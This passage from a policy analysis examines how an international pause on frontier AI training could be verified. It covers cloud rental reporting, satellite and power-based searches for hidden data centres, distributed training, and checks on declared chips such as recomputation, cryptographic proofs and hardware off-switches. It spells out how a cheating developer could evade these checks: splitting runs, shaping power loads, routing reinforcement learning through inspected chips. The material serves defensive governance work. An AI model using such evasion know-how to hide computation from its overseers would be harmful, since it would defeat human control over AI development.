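BIS's legal case for restricting rentals is strongest for new shipments. Export law has long allowed it to refuse a licence because of what the buyer will do with the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. The case is weaker for chips already abroad, because BIS has to argue that a data centre in Bangkok "transfers" a chip when it signs a new customer, even though the chip keeps the same owner and stays where it is. The courts may not settle this soon, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from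 most ordinary judicial review. Many foreign operators will comply anyway, since they need BIS's approval to buy more chips.

Nvidia seems to have prepared for the older 50 per cent test. Shortly before the rule appeared, it reportedly told cloud providers to sell no more than 49 per cent of their capacity to Chinese customers. That limit would not be enough under section 744.24. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, yet be more than six times over the new threshold.

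As written, the rule doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips that stay there have not been exported. A Chinese company that cannot rent 1,000 H100s in Johor may still be able to rent them in Texas, unless another US law prevents it. American officials may be comfortable with this because they can subpoena an American provider. But it would be a large gap in a pause, since nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

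### What a pause would need from cloud providers

To detect a forbidden run split between providers, a verifier would need to learn from every provider in every participating country who each customer is, who owns it, how much computing it has used, and whether it has run any large jobs. The verifier could then add up the computing used by all companies with the same owner.

The natural unit for the total is the chip-hour, one chip reserved for one hour, because providers already use it for billing. At 40 per cent utilisation, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. Providers could report each customer's chip-hours every month, and the verifier would investigate any group of companies whose combined total approached 700,000. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, such a run would cost only about $2 million, so checking for unusually large payments would not be enough.

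Monthly totals would arrive too late to stop a fast run, since a customer with 10,000 H100s reaches 10^24 FLOP in three days. Providers would also have to report large reservations before they begin, with the number of chips, the dates and the stated purpose. This would fit the draft treaty's requirement to report runs above 10^22 FLOP beforehand. However, 10^22 FLOP is only about 7,000 H100-hours, so that requirement would affect many university laboratories and small companies.

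A pause agreement could forbid anyone to split computing between providers to stay under a reporting limit. Inspectors who found such a split would not have to prove that the pieces belonged to one training run. American law has a similar rule for cash. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is a crime even if the money was obtained legally.

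Large technology companies such as Google rent out chips and also train their own models on them, and no rental contract records that internal use. The reporting duty would have to cover a company's internal teams as well as its outside customers, because the largest developers would otherwise be the least visible.

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), an article from the small news site The Vanguard USA. These figures would show how much capacity an operator has and could reveal under-reported chip-hours, but they would not identify the operator's customers.

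### What a provider can and cannot see

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for using providers as a checkpoint. They argued that providers could keep records for governments, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. Their main technical claim was that providers can tell how much computing a job used, and whether it was training or inference, mostly from information they already have and without reading the customer's data or code.

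A provider knows how many chips a customer reserved, for how long, and how they are connected. It can also measure their power draw and the traffic on its own network. In a large training run, thousands of chips typically work near full power for weeks and exchange data constantly with one another, while little data enters or leaves the building. A chatbot service receives and sends a steady stream of short messages, and its power use rises and falls with the number of users. A provider that sees 4,000 chips running near full power for two months with almost no outside traffic has good reason to suspect training.

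The amount of computing is easier to establish than its purpose. Chip-hours set an upper limit that the customer can't dispute, since no chip runs faster than its peak speed. Power and traffic patterns are only circumstantial evidence of purpose. A physics simulation can look like training, and a customer who knows what the provider measures can send fake traffic or slow the job down. Reinforcement learning mixes the patterns of training and inference, and Heim and colleagues wrote before it became a major part of training advanced models.

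How much the provider sees also depends on what it sells. If it manages the software, it may know which programs the customer runs. Many large customers rent "bare metal", whole servers on which they install all the software themselves, and the provider sees little beyond power use and network traffic. Recent Nvidia chips can also encrypt a customer's data while processing it, so even the provider's staff can't read it.

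The provider cannot see the customer's contracts elsewhere, and it knows about the customer's owners only from registers and documents that may be false. It also earns money from the customer, so a neocloud that has been paid half of a $150 million contract in advance has a reason not to ask difficult questions. A verifier should therefore compare providers' reports with other evidence, such as electricity bills and site visits.

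### Customer privacy

Companies rent computers for work they want to keep secret. A competitor who learned that a drug company had reserved 5,000 chips could infer that it had started a major project, and foreign customers may not want their names in a US government database. This confidentiality objection is strongest against rules that let inspectors read data or code. A customer's identity and chip-hours reveal much less, and the provider already has both, but giving them to a government would still reduce confidentiality.

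An independent clearing house could reduce the number of customer names that providers have to disclose. Each provider would replace the customer's name with a code and send the clearing house the code and the number of chip-hours used. All providers would create the codes with the same secret key, so a customer would have the same code everywhere, but nobody without the key could work out the name by encoding a list of known companies. The clearing house would add up the hours for each code and ask for the name only if the total passed the limit. Companies with the same parent would have to share a code, so providers would still have to check ownership first, and someone would have to guard the key.

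A high reporting limit would also protect most customers. At 700,000 H100-hours, the duty to report would fall mainly on companies that spend millions of dollars on computing, and asking who owns those companies would be reasonable. If the limit were 7,000 hours, the clearing house would hold records on thousands of ordinary research projects to catch a few customers who split their work into very small pieces. Negotiators could apply the lower limit only to customers who rent from several providers at once, and keep the higher one for the rest, but the clearing house would need at least the smaller customers' codes to identify which of them do this.

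A pause between the United States and China would make this harder, because a single clearing house would need figures from both Amazon and Alibaba. If each country had its own clearing house, each would miss half of a run that a customer split between the countries. The two clearing houses could exchange coded totals without names, but each government would still have to trust that the other's providers had reported all their customers, including any that worked for the state.

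## Looking for undeclared data centres

Cloud providers can report only on chips they admit to having. If a government does not declare a cluster, inspectors have to find the building, its staff or the purchases that supplied it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected country from methods that need its approval. The difference matters because a cheating government can withhold its approval.

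### How much power a hidden site needs

A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,250 H100s. At 700 watts each, the chips alone draw 2.3 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the institute estimates the size of data centres, often multiplies chip power by 1.74 to include the rest of the servers and the network, then by 1.2 to 1.4 for cooling and other losses:

3,250 × 700 watts × 1.74 × (1.2 to 1.4) = 4.7 to 5.5 megawatts

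*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. It estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 150 megawatts with their servers and network, which is 4.9 megawatts for 3,250 before cooling. About 1,400 of Nvidia's newer B200s could do the same work on a little over 3 megawatts.

Five megawatts would supply roughly 4,000 American homes, but it is an ordinary load for an industrial site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. They also describe how a site's cooling equipment changes with its size.

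| H100s | Power with cooling | Cooling visible from outside | What else looks like this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 3,250 | 5 megawatts | Small towers or rows of chillers | Some factories and large hospitals |
| 1,000 | 1.5 megawatts | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.15 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

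Koopmanschap and Barten allow only 1 kilowatt per H100, so they equate 10 megawatts, the size above which satellites work well for finding data centres, with 10,000 chips. By the fuller calculation, 10 megawatts would power only 6,000 to 7,000 chips.

### What satellites can see

Epoch AI's public map of AI data centres is the best available test of how well outsiders can find them. It began with 13 of the largest American sites, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By 3 December 2026, it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. The range is wide because nobody knows the exact total.

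Analysts look for three features that together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then estimate the site's power from the number, type and size of the cooling units. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, however, Epoch AI at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts. It now expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. With an error that large, a site declared at 100 megawatts could be using 140, enough extra power for some 30,000 undeclared H100s.

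Epoch usually learns about a data centre from company announcements, news reports or permits before it looks at any images, so the 46 per cent isn't a detection rate for hidden sites. For example, it read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched the county and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding a cluster would not announce its location. Epoch does sometimes find sites by accident, and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio.

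The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* similarly finds that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction but "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", since little changes outside once a building is finished. In Ajman, United Arab Emirates, images showed construction yards in May 2024, five months before the developer announced its data centre. Later images contradicted the developer's claim to have finished the steel structures by April 2025. In Memphis, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had permission for 15. In both cases, the analysts already knew where to look and had a claim to check.

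Some data centres also lack the telltale features. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch says it may be missing many sites below 100 megawatts. The program that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on for their 10-megawatt figure missed four sites, the largest drawing 3.2 megawatts. A site with 3,250 H100s would draw more than that, but less than the smallest size at which the program was reliable, so the test doesn't show whether the program would find it.

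Looking for smaller cooling equipment would turn up too many buildings to inspect. About 3 per cent of American commercial buildings, or roughly 180,000, have central chillers. If 100 inspectors each visited one building a day, 200 days a year, they would need nine years to see them all.

### Heat and electricity

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building must remove. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range day and night, because a data centre's chips and cooling run constantly. Infrared satellites could therefore show that a finished data centre is running, which a photograph usually can't, although a factory that works around the clock can look just as warm. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises this service to investors and regulators, but its claims concern data centres whose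 locations the customer already knows.

Electricity records are more informative. Most commercial buildings use much more power by day than at night, while data centres use nearly the same amount around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and telephone exchanges, but the list of candidates above 10 megawatts is manageable. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres of that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. The estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000.

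Foreign inspectors can't rely on these records if the government controls the utility, but they can look for power lines and substations. Scher and colleagues think it unlikely that any large data centre today gets its power through buried lines, and they note that public satellite images show the lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power. This evidence only helps with very large sites, because a 5-megawatt connection is ordinary for a factory and may need no new high-voltage line.

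### Purchases, customs and money

A data centre needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches as well as chips. Baker and colleagues propose using suppliers' public statements and confidential documents to find hidden sites. Inspectors could compare each supplier's deliveries with the declared data centres and ask about equipment that went elsewhere.

Network equipment is probably the most useful to follow, because few buildings need so much of it, whereas transformers and chillers go to every kind of building. Teague and colleagues describe a design in which 8,192 chips use 292 large switches, so 3,250 chips would need roughly 115. By Epoch's average costs, a site of this size would cost about $150 million, of which only $48 million would go on land, construction and utilities. A tax office or bank could notice a payment of that size, but it would not stand out in a large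 country's construction industry. Nobody appears to have tested how small a data centre these records could reveal. The records are least reliable where the suppliers answer to the government that is cheating.

Customs and sales records have already missed far more chips than a hidden site would need. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news reports that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. It estimates the true total at 290,000 to 1.6 million, with a median of 660,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips don't appear in those sources, and the 3,250 H100s needed for a hidden site would be about 0.5 per cent of the total.

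Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips have no known owner. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that they could trace most of the rest, which would leave about a million. That remainder is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but it is 300 times the size of the site in this example.

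### Underground and underwater sites

Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could train a frontier model under the sea on 100,000 H100-equivalents. They found that power and cooling are feasible, but that maintenance is a severe obstacle. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Technicians constantly have to reseat cables and replace parts, which is hardly possible inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. The largest installation the study describes, off Shanghai, runs at 2.3 megawatts and isn't fully submerged.

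Heat would probably reveal a running underwater data centre only in shallow, calm water. Listening for it would work slightly better, although a sound is hard to trace to its source. Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables and they normally broadcast their positions. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would more likely use an underground site or an industrial building on land.

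Much less is known about undeclared data centres. Scher and Thiergart point out that intelligence agencies already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction and could look for data centres the same way. It is unclear how well this would work for a site of a few megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten say that active concealment is one of the least certain parts of their analysis.

### Staff and spies

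Every hidden site needs people who know about it. At the per-chip rate of Meta's Llama training run, 3,250 H100s would have about three interruptions every two days, so technicians would have to be on hand. Others would order the equipment, write the training code and guard the building. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists whistleblower protection among its verification tools, and MIRI's draft treaty would give rewards and safe harbour to researchers who report secret projects.

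If each of n people has a chance p of reporting the site in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each member of staff independently has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, the chance of at least one report is 39 per cent with a staff of 50 and 99 per cent with a staff of 500. These numbers are illustrative. A government can choose loyal people, watch them and threaten their families, which could bring each person's chance of reporting close to zero. It can also tell most of them that the project is legal. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use but call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. They say much the same of interviews, whose effectiveness depends on whether staff can lie convincingly.

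Intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the other government's consent. They could find sites of any size, including ones that satellites miss. But they may refuse to explain how they know, since that would expose their sources, and other countries would then have to take their word for it. Intelligence is therefore most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

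### Training across many small sites

Even a perfect search for sites above 5 megawatts would miss a large training run if a developer could spread it across smaller sites connected over the internet. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) presents a simulator for estimating how efficient this would be with DiLoCo and similar methods, in which the sites combine their results only occasionally.

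Most of the loss comes from averaging the copies of the model that the sites train separately. Two copies can each improve in a different way, and their average may be worse than either. With many copies, averaging can waste 10 to 85 per cent of the computing. Slow connections themselves cause little of the loss. Exchanging updates less often wastes about 2 to 10 per cent of the computing, and compressing the updates wastes about 1 per cent. Small sites also have limited memory, which forces the developer to train a smaller model for longer than is efficient.

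A run of 10^25 FLOP spread across sites connected at 100 megabits per second, about the speed of a home connection, costs roughly three times as much as one in a single data centre. The extra cost grows quickly with the size of the run. Rahman estimates that if every site stayed within MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the hardware would cost $31 million for a run of 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for a run of 10^26. The larger run would also produce a model only as good as one trained efficiently in one place with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

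Actual runs of this kind have been much smaller. Rahman most recently checked the estimates against Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights that its developers trained over the internet. Its chips spent 94.5 per cent of their time computing, and compressing the updates 146-fold barely affected quality. If it learned from about as much text as DeepMind's similarly sized Chinchilla, the run took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, one-sixteenth of 10^25. For anything larger, Rahman extrapolates from smaller experiments, usually with pessimistic assumptions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if the methods keep improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

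The total number of hidden chips therefore matters more to inspectors than the size of the largest site. Suppose a developer spread a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP over ten sites and needed three times as many chips as it would at a single site. Each site would have about 1,000 H100s and draw 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a large hotel. No search for buildings can reliably find sites that small, so inspectors would have to rely on the inventory of chips. Even if they found one site, its owner could deny any link to the others.

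As a partial remedy, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, even if its computing power is below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A secret frontier-scale run would then cost nearly twice as much and need five times as many sites.

### Could a state hide enough?

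MIRI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep such a network secret. Governments would locate nearly all existing chips when the agreement began. Technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of small sites, and some of them would reveal the network. Inspectors who found one site could follow its connections to the rest. This argument is strong for the largest runs but weaker for a run of 10^25 FLOP. In Rahman's simulator, a run of that size needs only a few dozen sites, or fewer than 200 after a fivefold increase.

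The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more worried about what a state could do before a deal. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to slow AI. A comment on the group's post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate that China, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range covers 80 per cent of the likely outcomes and does not account for the chance that the diversion is discovered later. The group says its members had different intuitions and the uncertainty remains substantial.

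The two positions are closer than they seem. The world now has roughly 50 million H100-equivalents, so even if governments located 99.9 per cent of them, 50,000 would be missing. That matches the low end of the AI Futures Project's range and is enough for 15 simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^25 FLOP. The two sides disagree mainly about whether staff, spies and inspectors would find those chips in time.

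Several weak detection methods can be strong in combination, but only if they fail independently. Five independent methods that each have a 30 per cent chance of exposing a site in a year would together have an 83 per cent chance. A government that controls the utility, the customs service and the builders can defeat several methods at once, which might leave only satellites and foreign spies. Two such methods would together have a 51 per cent chance of exposing the site in a year but only a 16 per cent chance in 90 days, and the training run could be over by then.

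An undeclared site with 100,000 H100s would probably be found, because it would draw 150 megawatts and take a large workforce to build, and satellites could watch the construction. A site with 3,250 H100s would probably be hard to find, especially if the state makes its own chips and prepares before the agreement starts. Governments could test this by having one of them set up a 5-megawatt cluster, tell only a neutral referee where it is, and let the others search for it.

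## Checking that declared chips are not training

A government can violate a pause by training models on chips it has openly declared. An inventory shows where the chips are, but a pause still allows them to run chatbots for users, and inspectors can't tell by looking at a server whether it is running a chatbot or training a new one. They therefore need evidence of what the chips are computing, and owners will want them to get it without copying models or reading customers' messages.

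### Switching the chips off

The surest method is to cut the power. Inspectors disconnect the servers, seal the cables and meter the building's electricity supply. Servers can't train anything without electricity, so nobody has to trust their software or look at their data. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, describes this as a last resort for states that don't trust subtler monitoring.

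A shutdown would also end inference on those chips. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At a rental price of $3 an hour each, a day without them would cost about $1.2 billion in computing alone, and the businesses that depend on the models would lose more. If governments left a tenth of the chips on, inspectors would need another method to check those 1.6 million H100-equivalents. An owner who expelled the inspectors could also reverse a shutdown quickly by reconnecting the cables. A shutdown makes most sense in the first weeks of a pause, while inspectors install something less costly.

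*The Closing Window* mentions another fallback, in which states show each other everything that runs on their chips. Services would continue, but companies would expose their models and their customers' data to a rival country. Most research on workload verification looks for a way to avoid both stopping services and exposing this information.

### Logs and power sensors

The easiest evidence to obtain is the owner's declaration of which models it runs, along with logs of the jobs on each chip and the number of tokens they processed. Inspectors can check the logs with arithmetic, because inference takes about two operations per token for each weight the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could process about 1.7 trillion tokens a day. If the logs show 0.9 trillion, the owner needs to explain what nearly half the computing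 was used for.

The explanation may be innocent. Demand falls at night, and chips that generate text one token at a time often wait for data from memory, so they may run far below 40 per cent. This test exposes crude lies but leaves a wide margin for subtler ones. The owner also writes the logs, and the Super Micro case showed that agreement among one person's documents is weak evidence.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification for gathering evidence that doesn't depend on the chips' owner. Three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, taps on the network cables, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. Taps and sensors sit outside the chips, so inspectors can build them and the owner can take samples apart to look for spying equipment. Many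 of these devices did not exist or had not been rigorously tested when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025.

A power sensor on the cable that feeds a rack records moment-to-moment changes in current. In ordinary training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle every few seconds, calculating at high power and then drawing less while they exchange updates. A program can compare the recording with examples from known jobs without seeing the data the chips are processing.

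This evidence is as circumstantial as a cloud provider's measurements, because an owner can shape the load to resemble a chatbot's. Power sensors are more convincing for simpler claims, such as that half the racks in a building are idle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists power sensors, recomputation and cryptographic proofs among the subjects of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

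### Recomputing a sample of answers

A verifier can get much stronger evidence by repeating some of the work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system for MIRI that technicians could add to existing data centres. An inspection would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner declares the model and software it is running.
2. Taps record what enters and leaves the servers.
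3. The verifier picks some of the recorded requests at random.
4. Each side runs those requests again on computers it trusts.
5. The two sides compare their results with each other and with the answers that left the servers.

Neither side has to trust the other's computers. If the recomputed answers match, the servers really did produce them with the declared model.

Two runs of the same computation often differ slightly even when no one is cheating, which makes checking difficult. AI chips round their results, so the total can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Suppose a chip kept only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of such additions for every word, and small differences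 can change which word comes next.

Verifiers have usually dealt with this by tolerating some mismatches. In current prototypes, about 1 per cent of the output could come from another model without raising suspicion, according to Joshua Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* (2026). *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines how much a thief could hide within the tolerance. Its scheme is meant to catch someone smuggling a model's weights out of a data centre in ordinary-looking answers, and it lengthens such a theft from two days to over a year. This is a strong defence against stealing a very large file, but it is less reassuring for a pause because some kinds of training need to move much less data.

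*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of the mismatches are avoidable. Cankaya ran standard, unmodified software on rented Nvidia chips and repeated the same requests under different conditions. The results matched to the last bit when five things stayed the same: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. They also matched across different chips of the same type. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

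Owners know four of those five facts in advance and would only have to record the fifth, the batch size, at each step. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors, so a verifier would not need to own the same hardware. In a test on part of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, all 71 million intermediate values matched.

Exact matching makes possible a new check for secret requests that an owner adds to a batch and leaves out of the logs. Batch size often affects rounding, so the extra requests could make the declared answers slightly wrong. The check won't always catch them, because batch size made no difference under some conditions.

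Random sampling keeps the workload low, as it does when inspectors look for missing chips. With 3,200 checks, a verifier has a 96 per cent chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in a thousand. Making that many checks every day for 90 days would give a 94 per cent chance of catching an owner who misreports one record in 100,000. By Cankaya's figures, a day's checks would occupy about 30 server processors, allowing for a tenfold slowdown from imitating the rounding.

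So far these results cover only inference on Nvidia's chips. Training software more often adds numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can choose versions that don't. Cankaya's imitation program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of today's leading models. The experiments did include several mixture-of-experts models, and nearly all of them gave repeatable results.

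### Proof without the weights

Recomputation requires someone to run the model again, so the owner may have to hand its weights to an adversary, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Clymer's post. Cankaya's system would restrict what the two sides share, and Clymer points to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless on its own.

A cryptographic proof avoids the problem. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with the universities EPFL and MIT and the company StarkWare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the model's owner first publishes a commitment, a 6.5-megabyte file that ties the owner to one exact set of weights. For each request, the owner's computer then produces a proof that the committed model wrote the reply.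 The verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested the system on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One H100 processed about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request was 18.8 megabytes and took 17 to 21 seconds to check. Making proofs took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load.

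A company could not afford to prove every reply at that price. But if the speed held for longer requests, one H100 could prove 3,200 replies of 6,000 tokens each in about two days, so proving a random sample would be affordable. The software is still a prototype. Anthropic does not guarantee that the research paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match, and people have to manually audit the part of the software that makes the proofs.

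Neither recomputation nor a proof shows that the chips did nothing else, because a server can answer every sampled request correctly and still use its spare capacity for forbidden computation.

### Limiting the links between servers

Another approach is to make forbidden training impractical rather than detect it, by restricting the constant exchange of updates that ordinary training depends on. Clymer considers replacing the fast cables between racks with ordinary ones, or adding simple devices that limit each rack to 100 kilobytes per second. The table shows the effect on a model with 70 billion weights, where one full update is 140 gigabytes.

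| Connection between racks | Speed per second | Time to send one update |
|---|---|---|
| Fast cluster cables | 400 gigabytes | 0.4 seconds |
| Ordinary network cables | 100 megabytes | 23 minutes |
| Text only | 100 kilobytes | 16 days |

Ordinary training needs at least thousands of sequential updates, so it would take decades at the lowest speed. Inference could continue because a rack with the power of 100 H100s receives only about 20 kilobytes of text per second, according to Clymer's estimate from Google's traffic in late 2025. Services that handle images or video would need an exception, and a model too large for one rack would slow down badly.

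Developers can also train with much less communication by using DiLoCo and compressed updates, which together could greatly shorten the delays. Clymer also warns that AI research could continue without any large training run, because developers could do thousands of small experiments, each within one rack, and send only the results.

The fast connections inside a rack would have to stay, because they are built into it and large models need them for inference. A rack equal to 100 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in about 290 days without sending data to other racks. Limits on links between racks would therefore seriously obstruct a frontier training run, but could not enforce MIRI's draft treaty without other checks.

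### Why reinforcement learning is the hard case

All these methods rely on training being different from inference, but in reinforcement learning the difference nearly disappears. Most of the computing can go into generating attempts at tasks, which is inference. The attempts leave the servers as text, which needs little bandwidth.

A developer could therefore generate attempts on declared chips that appear to be serving users, and adjust the weights at a small undeclared site. In Clymer's example, 95 per cent of the developer's computing power is under inspection and 5 per cent is hidden. Many attempts contribute little to training, so the hidden site could use only the best of them, and Clymer thinks the training might be almost as efficient as before.

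Inspections would still create two obstacles. The developer would have to load each new version of the model onto the declared chips, and would have to get the attempts past the taps even though the declared model could not reproduce them. Clymer expects that a determined developer could probably overcome both, given how much error current prototypes tolerate.

The assumption that a cheating developer could hide 5 per cent of its computing is generous. OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Five per cent of that would be 85,000, and satellites or staff would probably reveal a site that large. Clymer bases the figure on the record of intelligence agencies, whose estimates of hidden tanks, warheads and other weapons had a median error of 15 per cent, and accepts that chips will probably be easier to count.

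A much smaller site could still break a strict agreement. MIRI's draft treaty bans more than 10^23 FLOP of post-training, the stage where developers mostly use reinforcement learning. A hidden site with 3,250 H100s could perform that many operations in a day.

### Accounting for all the computing and memory

Clymer concludes that a verifier who checks inference can slow training substantially only if they account for more than 95 per cent of the chips' computing or memory, erase the memory every few minutes, or reduce the room for hidden data to below 0.01 per cent of the output.

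To account for the chips' computing, the verifier recomputes a sample of answers and measures how much work they took. It then scales this up to all the declared requests and compares the total with what the chips could have done. An idle chip and a secretly busy one both leave a gap between these two figures, so owners would have to switch idle racks off or give them a filler calculation whose answer the verifier can check.

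Clymer chose 95 per cent because a cheat who can secretly use less than 5 per cent of the declared chips gains little over one who runs everything at hidden sites. That margin is poorly suited to enforcing a FLOP limit. In OpenAI's case, the unexplained 5 per cent could perform 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. To rule out a run of 10^24, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.98 per cent of the computing. Slow links make it harder for an owner to combine small unexplained amounts of computing on thousands of racks.

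A model takes up memory, so a verifier can check for a hidden one by having each chip fill its memory with random-looking numbers that take time to generate. The verifier then asks for a few of the numbers without warning. A chip that has stored something else can't produce the missing numbers quickly enough. Filling the memory also erases anything the chips were secretly storing, such as a half-trained model, and the owner reloads the approved model afterwards.

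The check has to cover almost all of the chips' memory, because a secret model could fit in a tiny fraction of it. One hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each have about 19 terabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model would take up 0.005 per cent of that. Chips also reserve memory for their own internal software, which outsiders may be unable to inspect. If frequent wiping worked, the owner would have to send any secret model to the chips again after every wipe, which would take about eight hours for a three-gigabyte file at 100 kilobytes per second.

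Reducing the room for hidden data to 0.01 per cent would require a hundredfold improvement on today's prototypes. Cankaya's exact matching suggests that this is possible for data hidden in a server's answers, but the method doesn't cover information that leaves by other routes, such as the timing of the server's messages.

### Checks inside the chip

Chips could also keep records of their activity, such as the fingerprints of model weights in Shavit's design. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the broader aim as hardware that can certify how it was used without revealing the secret details of training. A chip might, for example, sign a statement that it ran only approved models.

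A more forceful version would stop the chip from working without permission. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, each controlling an essential part. If the chip stops receiving permission, the blocks shut it down, and an owner would have to defeat many of them to get it working again. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a slowdown by the United States and China, would eventually use a similar mechanism. Either country could halt the chips at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

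Such chips could be checked every second at almost no cost, but most existing chips lack these features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that new hardware usually takes years to design and make, and that replacing what people already own takes longer. China would also have to trust a security block designed by an American company. Beijing already suspects a kill switch, and an off-switch that Washington could use would be one. Baker and colleagues' external taps and sensors are less elegant, but a verifier can attach them to old chips.

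### Chips that cannot usefully train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, and governments would phase out the older chips as the new ones became available.

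Unlike inference, training must work backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then store the new weights. An inference-only chip would lack some of the hardware this requires. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group, gives the example of chips whose circuits contain the weights of one approved model. Such chips exist, but buyers have little use for them while companies replace their models every few months, so a pause would make them a better investment.

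The strictest version of this idea fixes the model's weights in the chip's circuits. The backward calculation in training uses mostly the same multiplications as inference, so a flexible inference chip might be able to train slowly. A chip with fixed weights can't be retrained. It also can't load each new version of a secret model, which blocks the division of labour that makes reinforcement learning hard to catch. It could still write text that a hidden site uses as training data. A company that found a dangerous flaw in the model would have to replace the chip, which would be expensive.

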